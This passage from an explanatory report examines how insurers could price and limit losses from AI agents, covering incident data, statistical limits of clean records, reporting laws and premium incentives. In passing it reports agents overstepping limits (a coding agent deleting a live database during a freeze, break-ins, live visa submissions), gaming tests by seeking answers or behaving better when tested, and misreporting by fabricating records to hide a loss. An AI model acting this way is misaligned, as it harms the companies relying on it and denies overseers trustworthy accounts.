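You can't tell from a bond's price how likely investors think a loss is. Suppose a bond pays a spread of 10% and its catastrophe model puts the expected loss at 1.5%. Investors might believe the model and want another 8.5 points for taking an unfamiliar risk that they can't easily sell. Or they might think the true expected loss is 5% and want only 5 points on top. The spread could also fall as investors became used to cyber bonds, even if attacks had become more likely.

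The cyber bond market is also too small to test prices for the largest losses. Cyber bonds make up 1.3% of all catastrophe bonds, or less than $800 million if the whole market is about $60 billion. The faulty update in the example would cost more than six times that. To cover that loss with bonds, insurers would have to attract many new investors, who might demand a higher spread than existing investors do.

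Trout and colleagues consider a much larger disaster that causes about $100 billion in direct damage. They think it could also erase several trillion dollars of economic output if insurers suddenly withdrew cover. Holding $100 billion of capital at 10% would cost $10 billion a year, about two-thirds of the cyber premiums insurers collected worldwide in 2025. For losses on that scale, they propose a mix of catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, special liability rules and government backstops.

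## The data insurers would need

Clients can supply some of the data an insurer needs to use the premium formula that Trout and colleagues propose. Model providers, rival insurers and past victims hold much of the rest. Some of the figures for agents that copy themselves don't exist yet.

| Pricing input | Data that would supply it | Does it exist, and who holds it? | Why it is or isn't shared |
|---|---|---|---|
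| Probability of a loss | Claims and near misses | Few claims so far, held by insurers; companies that use agents know of some near misses | Insurers compete on data; companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Severity | Dollar cost of each incident | Plentiful for ordinary data breaches, scarce for agents; held by insurers and victims | Claims files and settlements are usually confidential |
| Exposure | Usage volume | Yes; held by model providers, cloud companies and clients | Providers protect customers' privacy and their own sales figures |
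| System specification | Permissions and safeguards | Yes; held by clients | Clients disclose it when they apply, but not always accurately |
| Risk of each task, and cause of a loss | Logs of agent actions | Often incomplete; held by clients and providers | Logs contain customers' data and can become evidence in court |
| Probability of rare failures | Capability and containment tests | For some models; held by developers, government institutes and researchers | Testers publish many results, but seldom for a client's own set-up |
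| Accumulation loading | Maps of who depends on which model | No complete map; each provider knows its own customers | Customer lists are commercial secrets |
| Spread and size of a loss | Time taken to detect and stop an agent | A few cases; held by victims and developers | Companies rarely publish full timelines |

### Claims, near misses and costs

Because there are so few agent claims, Xu and colleagues use records of other losses, such as cyber claims, to check that their assumed costs are plausible, but not to estimate how often agents fail. Zhu notes that cyber insurers also started with scenarios and estimates of exposure before they had extensive claims data.

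Agent failures can be hard to count because many go unnoticed. Trout and colleagues point out that an agent can appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results. If a purchasing agent overpaid suppliers by 1%, the company might blame rising prices and never look for a fault. Even when the damage is obvious, the cause can be unclear. For example, an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw deleted a Meta director's inbox. Li says thin logs and agents' unpredictable behavior made it difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why.

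Several public databases collect AI incidents, mostly from news reports. They don't require entries to explain how an agent caused the harm, which is the largest gap for an insurer. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares four of these databases, including the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's monitor, and proposes a new database that would require this explanation. Court records are less useful than they could be because many cases settle privately and others take years.

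The number of public reports is also a poor guide to how often a type of incident happens. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between an incident and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit its definitions. If one type of incident has a 90% chance of passing each filter, 53% of cases reach the database. If another has a 50% chance, fewer than 2% do. Two equally common problems would appear to differ in frequency by a factor of 34. A shocking chatbot reply is likely to pass all six filters, while the deletion of a company's own database may go unreported if the company quietly restores it.

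### The AIUC incident index

AIUC, the agent insurer, has compared public incidents with usage to try to measure whether AI is becoming more reliable. Trout and colleagues report that from 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the period.

The incident index averages four series: generative AI cases in AIID, OpenAI's figures on reported and removed content, similar figures from Anthropic that include banned accounts, and lawsuits. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on AI models. AIUC counts spending twice to give business use more weight. It also recalculated the ratio without one or two series at a time, and it clearly fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception relied on series with little or no data for 2023.

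Trout and colleagues caution that three yearly figures are too few to establish a trend. They also note that the incident index mixes actual harm with misuse that companies blocked and unproven allegations in lawsuits. Consumer use dominates the usage index, although the insurance they discuss is mainly for businesses, which have reasons to keep their failures quiet. The ratio also doesn't show the absolute level of risk or the size of the losses, and they think the worst losses are growing.

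The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's content moderation figures grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the rate per message fell only about 12%. OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, which would hide some of the improvement. But the difference between 12% in one year and 80% in two is large enough that an insurer shouldn't cut its prices based on the index.

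Even if the index is right, total incidents in 2025 were about 3.8 times those in 2023. A client whose usage and incident rate both followed the index would have had the same increase, and an insurer that set the premium by company revenue might have missed it.

### Permissions, safeguards and logs

Insurers can ask clients directly about permissions and safeguards. Snape reports in *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* that the risk modeler CyberCube suggests asking whether agents have only the access they need, whether a safeguard applies before high-impact actions such as deleting data, and whether the company can notice and respond to abnormal behavior. Trout and colleagues would also ask about the people in charge, including whether they can explain the main safeguards and how often staff override the agent.

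Companies' answers to insurers' questionnaires may be unreliable, because companies misunderstand the questions or misrepresent their security. Underwriters may also be too trusting. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five companies in a separate Deloitte survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups and asked different questions, so the comparison suggests a problem but can't show how large it is.

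Insurers can check the answers against logs, provided the agent can't alter them. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database after being told to freeze all changes. It then created about 4,000 fake records that concealed the loss. An insurer that relied on the agent's account of its work would have seen nothing wrong.

### What is missing for self-replicating agents

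To estimate R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, and the chance of a first escape, insurers would need four quantities that nobody has measured well:

- **Attempts per period of use.** In replication tests, researchers tell the model to copy itself, so the results don't show how often an agent would try during ordinary work. The nearest public figure comes from Anthropic's review of 141,006 security test runs, which found three incidents, or about 2 per 100,000 runs. Those were break-ins during tests of hacking skill, and the rate in normal use could be far lower.
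- **Success outside tests.** An insurer would need results from real, defended networks, which researchers can't attack without permission.
- **Time to containment.** At least 88 days passed between the earliest of Anthropic's three incidents and its notice to the victims. This was a single break-in, and an agent that was actively spreading might attract attention sooner.
- **Reachable systems.** Internet scans can find exposed machines, but they may not show which ones could run a model or give an agent access to others.

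Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. The demonstration makes a loss from such a worm more plausible but doesn't establish its yearly probability. Matias and Zhang also report that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, but each tool may run on a single machine or on thousands.

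### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a serious loss. If the years are independent, the chance of 300 years without a serious loss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An insurer that has seen 300 agent-years without a serious loss (300 agents for one year, or 30 agents for ten) can therefore rule out a yearly chance of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

The 3/*n* rule for clean tests comes from the same reasoning. After *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate, *p*, is the solution to:

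(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to exp(−pn). Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, *p* is about 3/*n*. Ruling out rates above about 10% therefore takes 30 system-years without a loss, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 3,000. One loss in 300 system-years raises the upper bound from about 1% to about 1.6%, and the insurer would need about 475 system-years with no more than that one loss to bring it back to 1%.

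An insurer can't use a loss-free record to tell which of two low loss rates is correct. If the true rate is 0.1% per system-year, there is a 74% chance that 300 system-years will pass without a loss. If it is 0.01%, the chance is 97%. A loss-free record is therefore only weak evidence for the lower rate, although the expected loss at that rate is ten times smaller.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and identical, but agents that share a model are not independent. Suppose 300 companies use the same model for a year without a loss. The insurer has 300 trials for mistakes that arise in each company's own set-up, but only one for a fault that would affect every user at once. For that kind of fault, one clean year rules out only a yearly chance above 95%. Ruling out a 1% yearly chance would take about 300 clean years with the same model.

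Many risks fall between these extremes. A common correction for correlated trials divides the number of trials, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two trials. With a correlation of only 0.05, 300 system-years provide about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 15%.

The trials are not identical either, because the developer updates the model. If the developer replaces the model every four months, the 300 system-years become three sets of 100, and the current version's record rules out only rates above 3%. The insurer could include earlier versions' records if it knew that updates never made a model worse, but sometimes they do. Trout and colleagues recount that in 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after about a week because the model had become too flattering.

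Differences between clients cause a similar problem. If 270 of the 300 agents only summarize documents and 30 can make payments, the insurer has just 30 clean system-years of data on payments.

Insurers have sometimes priced rare disasters well without much data. Trout and colleagues say that nuclear insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, and a later study found this to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time had estimated one in 20,000. The comparison, which comes from Trout's earlier work, supports using engineering judgment when there are few past claims. But a reactor runs for decades on much the same design, so inspectors had far longer to study it than insurers have to study an AI model.

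### Why test results lose their value

Testing can produce trials much faster than ordinary use can, but the results soon go out of date. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy. A single skill can change even more sharply, as when results in Palisade's replication tests jumped from 6% to 81% between two Claude models.

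Some AI standards require new technical tests every quarter, according to Trout and colleagues. That may be affordable for common failures but too expensive for rare ones. The software company whose agent maintains databases needs 75,000 clean tests to confirm the agent's failure rate. Repeating them every quarter would take 300,000 tests a year, more than the 200,000 real tasks the agent performs.

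Another weakness of testing is that a model may recognize a test and behave better in it. Suppose the software company's agent recognized tests as accurately as the model in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT. Suppose also that it took 4 destructive actions per 100,000 tasks when it thought it was being tested and 40 when it didn't. Its overall rate would be 4.4 in tests and about 38 at work. The insurer would underestimate the expected loss by a factor of almost nine, and running more tests would only make it more confident in the wrong figure. A model that can recognize a test doesn't necessarily act differently, so the real error could be much smaller. To find out, the insurer would have to compare test results with logs from live use.

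Agents can also cheat on tests, so a high score may reflect access to the answers instead of skill. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face while looking for test answers. Cheating costs an insurer more when the test measures reliability. If an agent fails 2% of tasks but makes half of those failures look like successes, the insurer will measure a 1% failure rate and charge about half of what it should. Keeping the answers and the scoring system out of the agent's reach would help, but the Hugging Face case shows that even a large developer can fail to do this.

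### Sharing claims and near misses

Insurers could learn more from their existing claims data by pooling it. If ten insurers each have 30 system-years without a claim, each can rule out only annual claim rates above about 10%. Together they can rule out rates above about 1%, as long as their clients' risks are independent.

US law allows insurers to pool claims data, but Trout and colleagues see competition as the main obstacle to doing so. An insurer with better data can pick the safer clients and leave the others to its rivals. Large cyber insurers formed a joint data company, CyberAcuView, only in 2021. Trout and colleagues argue that hoarding data on AI agents will be less profitable because the data lose their value within months. That is plausible, but the same rapid loss of value makes pooled data less useful. AIUC, as a new insurer, also has more to gain from other companies' claims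 data than an established insurer has from AIUC's.

Insurance claims leave out near misses, which are more common than losses and may reveal a danger before anyone is harmed. The aviation industry has collected reports of near misses for decades. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System lets pilots and controllers report mistakes without fear of discipline unless they were grossly negligent, according to *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025). EU aviation rules provide for both compulsory and voluntary reports, protect the people who make them, and require identifying details to be removed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for AI, where companies may withhold reports to protect trade secrets.

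These reporting systems are better at revealing causes than rates. *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that, according to NASA, its reports can't be used to determine how often incidents happen or whether they are becoming more frequent. Pilots also still hold back from reporting. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites interviews in Greece in which pilots described fear of blame, stigma and damage to their careers. It also cites evidence that voluntary reports tend to follow accidents, so a rise may reflect greater attention instead of greater danger.

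Anonymity would be harder to provide in AI because there are so few large developers. If one reported that an agent had escaped from a test, readers could narrow the source to a few companies. *Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes broad categories instead of written accounts, so that each category contains enough reports to hide any one company. But an insurer needs to know the model version, permissions and safeguards, which are the details most likely to identify the source.

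The risk of lawsuits also discourages companies from reporting near misses, because a report could help someone who sues after a later accident. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests protecting companies from liability if they disclose near misses. Complete protection would go too far if it let a company escape responsibility for a danger it reported and then ignored. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court but let victims prove the same facts from the company's own records. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that aviation keeps accident investigators separate from both airlines and regulators, since either might otherwise suppress or politicize the findings.

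### Compulsory reports

Governments can require reports that companies wouldn't make voluntarily. California's law on advanced AI models took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These incidents include unauthorized access to a model's weights, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

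Illinois has set shorter reporting deadlines of 72 hours for certain incidents and 24 hours for the most urgent. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with many duties starting in 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It applies to developers of advanced models, not to companies that only use AI. New York's incident reporting law, noted in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), takes effect on the same day.

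The reporting thresholds can exclude even well-known incidents. Californian officials said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. PocketOS's deleted database would be even less likely to qualify, although it is closer to the losses that most policies would cover. Matias and Zhang point to a further gap in open models and in agents from outside the largest developers. Lower thresholds would capture more ordinary incidents but also burden many small companies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats the right scope of compulsory reporting as unresolved.

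The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the main duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI notes that the rules don't require an independent investigation. Insurers may learn little from such notifications, because Trout and colleagues expect regulators to keep much of the information.

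The US federal government has moved towards faster disclosure. In October, Anthropic revealed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after the practice form failed to load. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it appointed an official to design a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A bill in Congress would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). The visa applications caused no known loss, so they would never have appeared in claims data. Incident reports could show insurers failures like this one that they would otherwise miss.

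### Usage data from model providers

Incident reports count failures, but an insurer also needs to know how much work the agents did. Model providers and cloud companies already record much of this. Trout and colleagues suggest that, with the client's agreement, providers share which model version the client runs, how often its agents make payments or change outside systems, how often filters block a request, and whether humans give the required approvals. Cyber insurers already get security data from cloud companies in a similar way.

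Such data would help most when usage changes during a policy. AIUC's partners have seen usage jump when a company moves from a trial to full operation, though Trout and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. If the software company's agent went from 200,000 tasks a year to 800,000, its expected insured loss would rise from $80,000 to $320,000. An insurer that asked about usage only at renewal could undercharge for months.

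Payments, deletions and other high-impact actions are probably a better basis for the price than the amount of text a model processes. Providers count text differently, and a model that reasons at length can process far more of it without taking any more actions.

Clients may not want an insurer to see how they use AI, and totals would expose less than full logs. Providers may also be cautious, because the figures could reveal their sales to competitors, and detailed logs could show that the model caused a loss, which would help the client's insurer recover its payout from the provider. If a company runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer has no usage data to share, and the insurer has to rely on the client's logs.

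## How premiums affect companies that use agents

According to Xu and colleagues, an agent is worth using only if its benefit exceeds the combined cost of the premium, controls such as human review, and losses that insurance doesn't cover. The software company whose agent maintains customers' databases pays a premium of about $115,800 a year. It can also expect 0.8 claims a year and pays the first $50,000 of each, which adds $40,000. The agent is therefore worth insuring and using only if it benefits the company by more than $155,800 a year.

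Insurance can change a company's decision about using an agent in three ways. A high premium can discourage the company from using the agent at all. A discount can pay for a safeguard. And if the company would only risk using the agent with insurance, being able to buy cover leads to more use and possibly more harm.

### Paying for an approval step

Suppose the company could require a person to approve risky database changes. This costs $30,000 a year and halves the number of claims. The expected insured loss falls from $80,000 to $40,000 and CVaR95 from $316,000 to about $218,000, so the premium falls from about $115,800 to about $60,900. The company also saves $20,000 a year in deductibles. Its total savings of about $74,900 exceed the $30,000 cost, so it adopts the step.

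If the insurer can't tell whether a client uses the step and charges everyone the same, the company gets no discount for using it. The company would then spend $30,000 to save $20,000 in deductibles, so it doesn't adopt the step. Without insurance, it would have adopted the step, because it would have paid the full $150,000 for each claim and the step would have saved it $60,000 a year.

| Situation | Yearly cost without the step | Yearly cost with the step | Does the company adopt it? |
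|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $120,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
| Insurer checks the step and gives a discount | $155,800 | $110,900 | Yes |
| Insurer can't check and charges everyone $115,800 | $155,800 | $165,800 | No |

In the last row, moral hazard makes the company less careful than it would be without insurance. The second row has a parallel in computer security. According to *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, insurance leads a firm to spend more on protection if the insurer can observe the firm's security perfectly.

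An insurer with only a rough idea of how much the step helps could still offer a useful discount. The saving in deductibles already covers $20,000 of the step's cost, so any discount above $10,000, or about 9% of the premium, would make the step worthwhile.

An insurer that can't check the step could raise the deductible instead. With a deductible above $75,000, avoiding 0.4 claims a year would save the company more than $30,000, so it would pay for the step even without a premium discount. But the company would also bear more of each loss, which it bought insurance to avoid.

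Another option is a clause that lets the insurer refuse a claim if the safeguard was off. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* describes cyber policies that don't pay for losses linked to a failure to take reasonable security measures. The insurer then needs to check only the few cases that lead to claims. The clause gives the company a strong reason to keep the safeguard on, but an honest lapse could leave the company without cover and perhaps unable to pay the customers it harmed.

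### When cover leads to more use

Suppose the agent saves the software company $140,000 a year. Without the approval step, the agent isn't worth insuring. With the step and the discount, the total cost is $110,900, so the company comes out $29,100 ahead. Going uninsured would cost less, $90,000 in an average year, but the company would then have a 6% chance each year of two or more claims, which would cost at least $300,000. A small company might not survive that. With cover, two claims would cost it $100,000 in deductibles, so whether it uses the agent at all can depend on insurance.

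The extra use may well be worthwhile, since the agent saves more than it costs in losses and approvals. But the total number of losses can rise. Suppose 100 companies run agents like this without the approval step and have 80 losses a year. An insurer then offers cover to any company that adopts the step, and the number of companies using the agents grows to 250. The average number of losses per company halves, but the total rises to 100.

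The way the insurer charges also affects how much work a company gives its agent. Without the approval step, the software company's agent causes an expected loss of 60 cents a task, of which the company pays 20 cents in expected deductibles. If the premium is a fixed yearly sum, an extra task costs the company only those 20 cents, so it would give the agent a task that saves 50 cents, even though the expected loss is larger than the saving. If the insurer charged about 58 cents a task, the company would turn that task down. It would also turn down a task that saves 70 cents, which is more than the expected loss, because the loading brings the company's total cost to about 78 cents.

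Xu and colleagues warn that insured companies may also use agents in higher-stakes settings. For example, the software company might let its agent change customers' payment records once it is insured against the agent's mistakes. The insurer can limit this by specifying in the policy which work is covered, but only if it can tell when the agent's work changes.

Other kinds of insurance have encouraged people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. Trout and colleagues note that insurance lets subsistence farmers in developing countries invest in fertilizer and hardier crops, and that financiers won't lease aircraft to airlines without adequate insurance.

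AIUC estimates that about $200 billion of US economic output over ten years depends on whether AI is insured well. It started from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that AI will raise US output by up to 5.4% over that period. It then assumed that good insurance would raise the US score on an IMF index of AI readiness from 0.77 to 0.79, that bad insurance would lower it to 0.71, and scaled the forecast accordingly. The effect of insurance is therefore an assumption, and AIUC, which sells the insurance, chose its size.

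### Choosing which tasks to review

In Xu and colleagues' model, one review of a coding agent's work costs a software company about $80, so the company's $30,000 pays for 375 reviews a year. The agent completes 200,000 tasks a year and takes 8 destructive actions. To halve its claims, the company must stop about 4 of those actions, but if it picked 375 tasks to review at random, it would almost certainly miss all 8. The approval step can work only with a rule that picks out the dangerous tasks, such as requiring approval for any command that deletes live data.

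Xu and colleagues compared several such rules on 1,000 real logs of coding agents:

- Reviewing every task with a deletion, a database change or a financial action meant checking 25.7% of tasks, and reduced CVaR95 to $5,018 a task.
- Reviewing a task only when the expected reduction in claims was greater than the cost of the review meant checking 18.8%, and reduced CVaR95 to $3,069, or 72% below its level with no reviews.
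- Following the recommendations of a panel of AI models gave about the same protection as the cost-based rule, but meant checking 51.3% of tasks.

More accurate premiums without reviews did not change CVaR95. A premium changes who pays for a loss, and prevents the loss only if it leads someone to act differently.

These figures are better evidence about which tasks to check than about how many losses the checks would prevent. The logs came from finished tasks, so no reviewer stopped a harmful command. Xu and colleagues assumed how much a review would reduce the loss for each type of customer. In practice, a person who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may also approve a harmful one.

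Reviews can also make more work insurable. When Xu and colleagues set the charge for bad years at its highest level (λ = 1), the share of simulated tasks worth insuring rose from 51.5% without reviews to 67.5% with the best available control. On the real coding logs, it rose only from 83.6% to 83.9%. The simulated tasks included financial work with very large possible losses, so an insurer probably has most to gain by paying for reviews of that kind of work.

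### Has cyber insurance improved security?

Cyber insurers have tried for years to influence their clients' security. Some offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and many refuse clients with poor defenses. Pain and Romanosky describe an airport that Allianz turned down. Among other weaknesses, the airport didn't require remote users to log in with multifactor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone.

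Surveys suggest that insurers' requirements lead companies to spend more on security. Pain and Romanosky cite one in which about 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. In another, 76% had increased their security spending to apply for insurance. The surveys came from Delinea and Sophos, which both sell security products. The surveys also measured spending, which may not reduce breaches if a company buys a tool to satisfy its insurer but sets it up badly.

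Dingchen Ning, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, has studied how insurance affects security incidents. In a contribution to Pain and Romanosky's report, he describes a study that combined a large broker's records on US companies from 2019 to 2022 with incident data and security scores from outside firms. The study found no evidence that buying insurance made a company riskier, as measured by its security score or its chance of an incident. This is reassuring about moral hazard, but it doesn't show that insurance made companies safer.

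The same study helps explain why any improvement might be small. When insurers decided whom to cover, they relied more on applicants' answers to questionnaires than on the outside scores, even though the scores may predict claims better. For small firms at least, the scores had little influence on premiums. Insurers mainly protected themselves by limiting how much cover they sold. This resembles the case in which the software company's insurer can't check the approval step, although a low limit still gives a company a reason to prevent large losses. Ning adds that usually only large insurers have access to the scores, and that the firms producing them sometimes revise them after an incident, which makes the scores less useful for predicting the next one.

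Discounts can also be too small to matter. Pain and Romanosky give the example of a company that would have to spend $100,000 on security to save $10,000 on its insurance. For a small company with a $15,000 cyber premium, even a 25% discount is worth only $3,750 a year. Refusing to cover companies without a basic safeguard is likely to have more effect, since a company may need insurance to win contracts.

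Insurers find it harder to insist on safeguards when they are competing for business. Trout and colleagues argue that if insurers had required multifactor authentication earlier, they might have limited the surge in ransomware that drove up cyber insurance prices in 2020 and 2021. They expect the same problem with agents. A sensible requirement would be to give each agent access only to the tools and data it needs. But cyber insurance prices have mostly been falling since late 2023, so an insurer that set strict conditions for agents now could lose clients to competitors that ask for less.

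Some of what insurers do for security doesn't depend on price. According to Pain and Romanosky, insurers warned their clients in March 2024 about a flaw in Citrix software and explained how to fix it. They also cite research in which companies that regularly tested their plans for responding to an attack had fewer breach-related claims, but such companies may be more careful in other ways. In a survey by the insurer QBE, nearly a third of respondents didn't know that their policy included free help with managing risk.

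### Safer anesthesia and cheaper insurance

Malpractice insurance for US anesthesiologists is a more encouraging precedent. Trout and colleagues describe how insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims files, studied what had gone wrong and promoted safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices received discounts of 15% to 25%. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s.

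At least some of the discounts depended on things an insurer could check. *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, reports that from July 1990, Mutual Insurance in Alabama took 20% off the premiums of anesthesiologists who agreed to use two monitors and to document that they did. One monitor measures oxygen in the patient's blood, and the other measures carbon dioxide in the breath. An approval step that leaves a record in an agent's logs would give an insurer similar evidence.

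It is much less clear how many of those lives insurance saved. Anesthesiologists wrote the monitoring standards themselves, and a California insurer then began adding them to its policies, according to APSF's *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums*. That insurer's premiums for anesthesiologists had fallen relative to those for other doctors because claims had already improved. Other insurers had also cut their prices before the Alabama discount began. *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* (Pierce, 1989) reports that Harvard's insurer had reduced anesthesiologists' rates from five times the lowest rate for any doctor to three times. So lower premiums were at least partly a result of safer practice and can't fully explain it.

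Some of the price cuts applied to doctors regardless of how they worked. APSF reports that in one state, a typical anesthesiologist's premium was due to fall in 1991 from $17,219 to about $12,900 as part of a cut for all physicians. Anesthesiologists who joined a safety program would save a further $2,580, so the program accounted for less than 40% of their total saving.

There is also little direct proof that the monitors prevented deaths. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review of randomized trials in which the blood-oxygen monitor reduced episodes of low blood oxygen by 33% to 67% but had no statistically significant effect on deaths. The trials were too small to show whether the monitor prevents deaths. If 1 patient in 10,000 dies, a trial would need about 470,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a monitor halves the death rate.

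Anesthesia became safer in other rich countries too. *Anesthesia-Related and Perioperative Cardiac Arrest in Low- and High-Income Countries* combined many studies and found that cardiac arrests caused by anesthesia became 3.2 times rarer in highly developed countries after 1990. This figure can't be subtracted from the tenfold fall in US deaths because it measures cardiac arrests, but it suggests that a good part of the US improvement was part of a wider trend that US insurers didn't cause.

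The pooled claims probably did more for safety than the discounts, because every anesthesiologist, regardless of insurer, could learn from them which mistakes were killing patients. Discounts elsewhere in medicine have had mixed results. Medical Economics' *Malpractice premium discounts: They don't come easy now* reports that a New York insurer offered 5% off for attending a seminar, and up to 12% for some hospital doctors, but nearly 40% of its 14,000 clients didn't try to get the seminar discount. Some insurers dropped such discounts as ineffective. Having to document the use of a monitor gives a doctor a reason to switch it on, while attending a seminar doesn't require any change in the operating room.

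Insurers of agents would find it harder to repeat this success. Agents do more varied work than anesthesiologists, and their mistakes can be harder to notice than a patient's death. The models may also change before insurers have collected enough claims to learn from.

### What companies say and what they do

Trout and colleagues cite a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurers' group, in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for generative AI and more than two-thirds were willing to pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. In a separate survey, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions.

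These answers don't show that insurance would change what companies deploy. The leaders who slowed down were worried about errors. Insurance pays for errors but doesn't necessarily prevent them, so many might have slowed down even with full cover. An extra 10% may also be too little to insure an agent. Ten percent of a $15,000 cyber premium is $1,500, while cover for the software company's agent costs $115,800. Some companies would pay much more than 10%, but the survey figure doesn't show how many would pay a realistic price.

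Actual spending suggests that a lack of insurance hasn't held most companies back. Business spending on advanced AI models grew by more than 300% in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues. But in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was still silent cover, so some companies may have gone ahead because they assumed their existing policies would pay. If so, silent cover encouraged the use of agents while insurers charged nothing for the risk.

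Insurers have been adding AI exclusions to other policies, which should reveal how much companies relied on silent cover. A company that relied on it has a reason to buy AI insurance or use its agents less once it learns that the cover is gone. If it doesn't notice the exclusion, it will carry on as before and may discover the gap only when it makes a claim.

Some insurers have started to set conditions that could affect how companies use agents. Because Cowbell's new policy can cover an agent that acts without a required approval, clients have a reason to write down which actions need approval. Policies that cover only a declared model and purpose discourage a company from giving its agent riskier work without telling the insurer, but they may also lead the company to keep an older model until renewal, even if a newer one is safer.

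An insurer could test whether a discount for adopting an approval step reduces claims by offering it to a random half of its clients and comparing the two groups' claims after a year. If the clients resembled the software company and every client that was offered the discount adopted the step, the insurer would need about 60 clients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If only half adopted it, the insurer would need about 275 in each group.

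## Whether premiums restrain developers' releases

The software company in the earlier examples weighs a premium of about $115,800 against what one agent saves it. A developer about to release a new model weighs its premium against the profit from selling that model to thousands of such companies. It has a financial reason to wait only if:

Premium saved by waiting + uninsured liability saved by waiting > profit lost by waiting

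An insurer's price can affect a developer's decision to release a model only if the law makes the developer pay for harm the model causes and the developer buys insurance for it. The insurer must also base the price on the model and set it before the developer decides.

### What a developer saves by waiting

Suppose a new model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, for example by shutting down power grids in several countries. The expected harm is $1 billion. But a developer worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected cost is $100 million. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once the harm is large enough to bankrupt a developer, the developer has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse.

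Suppose another month of testing and repairs would cut the chance of disaster to 0.05% but cost the developer $400 million in profit. The delay would prevent $500 million of expected harm, more than it costs. The developer's own expected cost would fall by only $50 million, so it releases the model now.

Insurance barely changes this. If the developer buys $500 million of cover at 4% of the limit, it pays $20 million a year. The insurer can't lose more than $500 million, so halving the chance of the disaster reduces its expected loss from $500,000 to $250,000. Even if waiting saved the developer the entire $20 million premium, its total saving would be $70 million, far less than the $400 million of lost profit. Because no buyer would pay more than $500 million for $500 million of cover, the limit caps how strongly any premium can discourage a release.

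The premium matters more when the developer has more cover. The table adds the $50 million of uninsured liability to the premium saved under two pricing methods. In the middle column, the premium equals the insurer's expected loss from this disaster. In the last column, the insurer charges 4% of the limit now and would charge 2% after the extra month of testing.

| Cover | Total saved by waiting, premium equal to expected loss | Total saved by waiting, rate falling from 4% to 2% |
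|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $50.3 million | $60 million |
| $5 billion | $52.5 million | $150 million |
| $20 billion | $60 million | $450 million |

Only the last figure exceeds $400 million. A premium equal to the expected loss would reach $400 million only if the developer bought $700 billion of cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover across all its policies. Trout works for AIUC but says it didn't fund the article.

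A developer is unlikely to buy the $20 billion policy voluntarily. The policy would cost $800 million a year, 40 times the insurer's expected loss from the disaster, and most of the payout would go to victims whom the bankrupt developer couldn't have paid. A premium high enough to delay the release would therefore make the developer refuse the insurance.

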